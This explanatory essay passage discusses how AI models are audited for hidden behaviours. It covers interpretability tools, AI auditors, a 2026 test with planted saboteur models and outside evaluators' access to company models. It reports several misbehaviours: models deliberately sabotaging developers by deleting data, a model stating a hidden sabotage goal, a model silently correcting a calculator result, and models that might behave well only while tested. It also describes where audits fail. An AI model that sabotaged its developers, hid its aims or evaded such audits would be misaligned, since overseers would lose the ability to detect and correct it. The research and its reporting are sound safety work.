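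Nobody has an independent way to check such findings, so it is hard to know how far to trust them. Karvonen and colleagues observe that most of the examples in the cards are hedged for this reason. They regard their own null result as a bad sign for these harder questions, but only to the extent that the two kinds of question are alike.

Researchers can also use internal evidence more modestly, to suggest hypotheses that they then test in other ways. The developers of natural language autoencoders published four examples. In one, a model received a wrong result from a calculator, ignored it and reported the right answer without mentioning the discrepancy. The decoded activations suggested that the model had worked out the answer itself while reading the problem. Karvonen and colleagues found that Claude Opus could guess the cause of all four behaviours from descriptions that left it out.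 The tool may still have given the developers a reason to prefer one guess to another, but these examples do not show that it revealed more than the behaviour alone would have suggested.

### AI systems as auditors

AI auditors have some of the advantages that Lewis's interpreter has over people. They don't tire, they can all start from the same state, and a company can run as many as it can afford. Anthropic built one that writes tests for a given behaviour, and these distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88 percent of runs. Another auditor, which holds hundreds of conversations in parallel, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

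But a thousand auditors can try only a thousand times as many prompts as one, which is still a negligible share of all possible prompts. Anthropic found that its AI investigator also tended to fixate on its first hypotheses and lose track during long investigations.

In January 2026, Anthropic tested how reliable its own audits are. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They trained three to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. The other two were harmless. An AI auditor ran about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to study the results. He identified all five correctly. He was more than 97 percent confident about the saboteurs and gave each harmless model less than a 50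 percent chance of being a saboteur.

The AI auditor's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. One of the two it missed had written in its reasoning that "my actual hidden goal is to sabotage Anthropic". The auditor had flagged nearly all such conversations individually, but it left this evidence out when it summarized thousands of transcripts, many of which contained milder misconduct. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores. Because the auditor already had the evidence it needed, more data or computing power would not have helped unless it had also become better at judging what was important.

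Anthropic concludes that its audits would probably detect a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage the company. It does not extend this conclusion to models that sabotage subtly, hide their aims, or recognize a test and behave well until it is over. The saboteur models also misbehaved in some programming tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which made them easier to catch.

Human review and experiments can both check an AI auditor's verdict. Karvonen and colleagues scored predictions by counting how often the behaviour occurred before and after each edit, a count that doesn't depend on their AI investigator's explanations or judgement. Many studies have no such check at the last step. In AuditBench, for instance, another language model decides whether a guess matches the planted behaviour.

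Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a model is the best auditor of itself. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. They also trained each model to predict the other's behaviour, using the same data. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so the researchers found no evidence that a model has special access to the causes of what it does.

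### Who has the weights

Most of these experiments used open models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, and OpenAI does not release those of its leading models. Cywiński and colleagues noted in 2025 that outside auditors generally had only black-box access to models before release.

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* says Anthropic planned to give these evaluators access comparable to an employee's, so that they could observe training and talk to staff. A month later, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six employees of the nonprofit METR had offices, hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic.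 Anthropic withheld customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture.

The architecture matters to an interpreter because it specifies how the units connect. Without it, the weights are just a long list of numbers. METR's staff may still be able to use tools that Anthropic's employees have built, but on this description they do not have the full white-box access that many experiments on open models rely on.

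In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, evaluators may receive source code, training data and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). These could supply much of the model's history. Goodfire's researchers will examine the models' internals. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

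The companies choose the evaluators and have some say over what the public learns. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. Under the terms Anthropic announced later that month, it cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticize in public. Evaluators with the lowest level of access need Anthropic's approval to publish.

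Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, a team of six embedded evaluators will spend four months assessing whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, whether the models have tried to do so during tests or internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from the reports, but Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions and plans to list the questions it could not assess.
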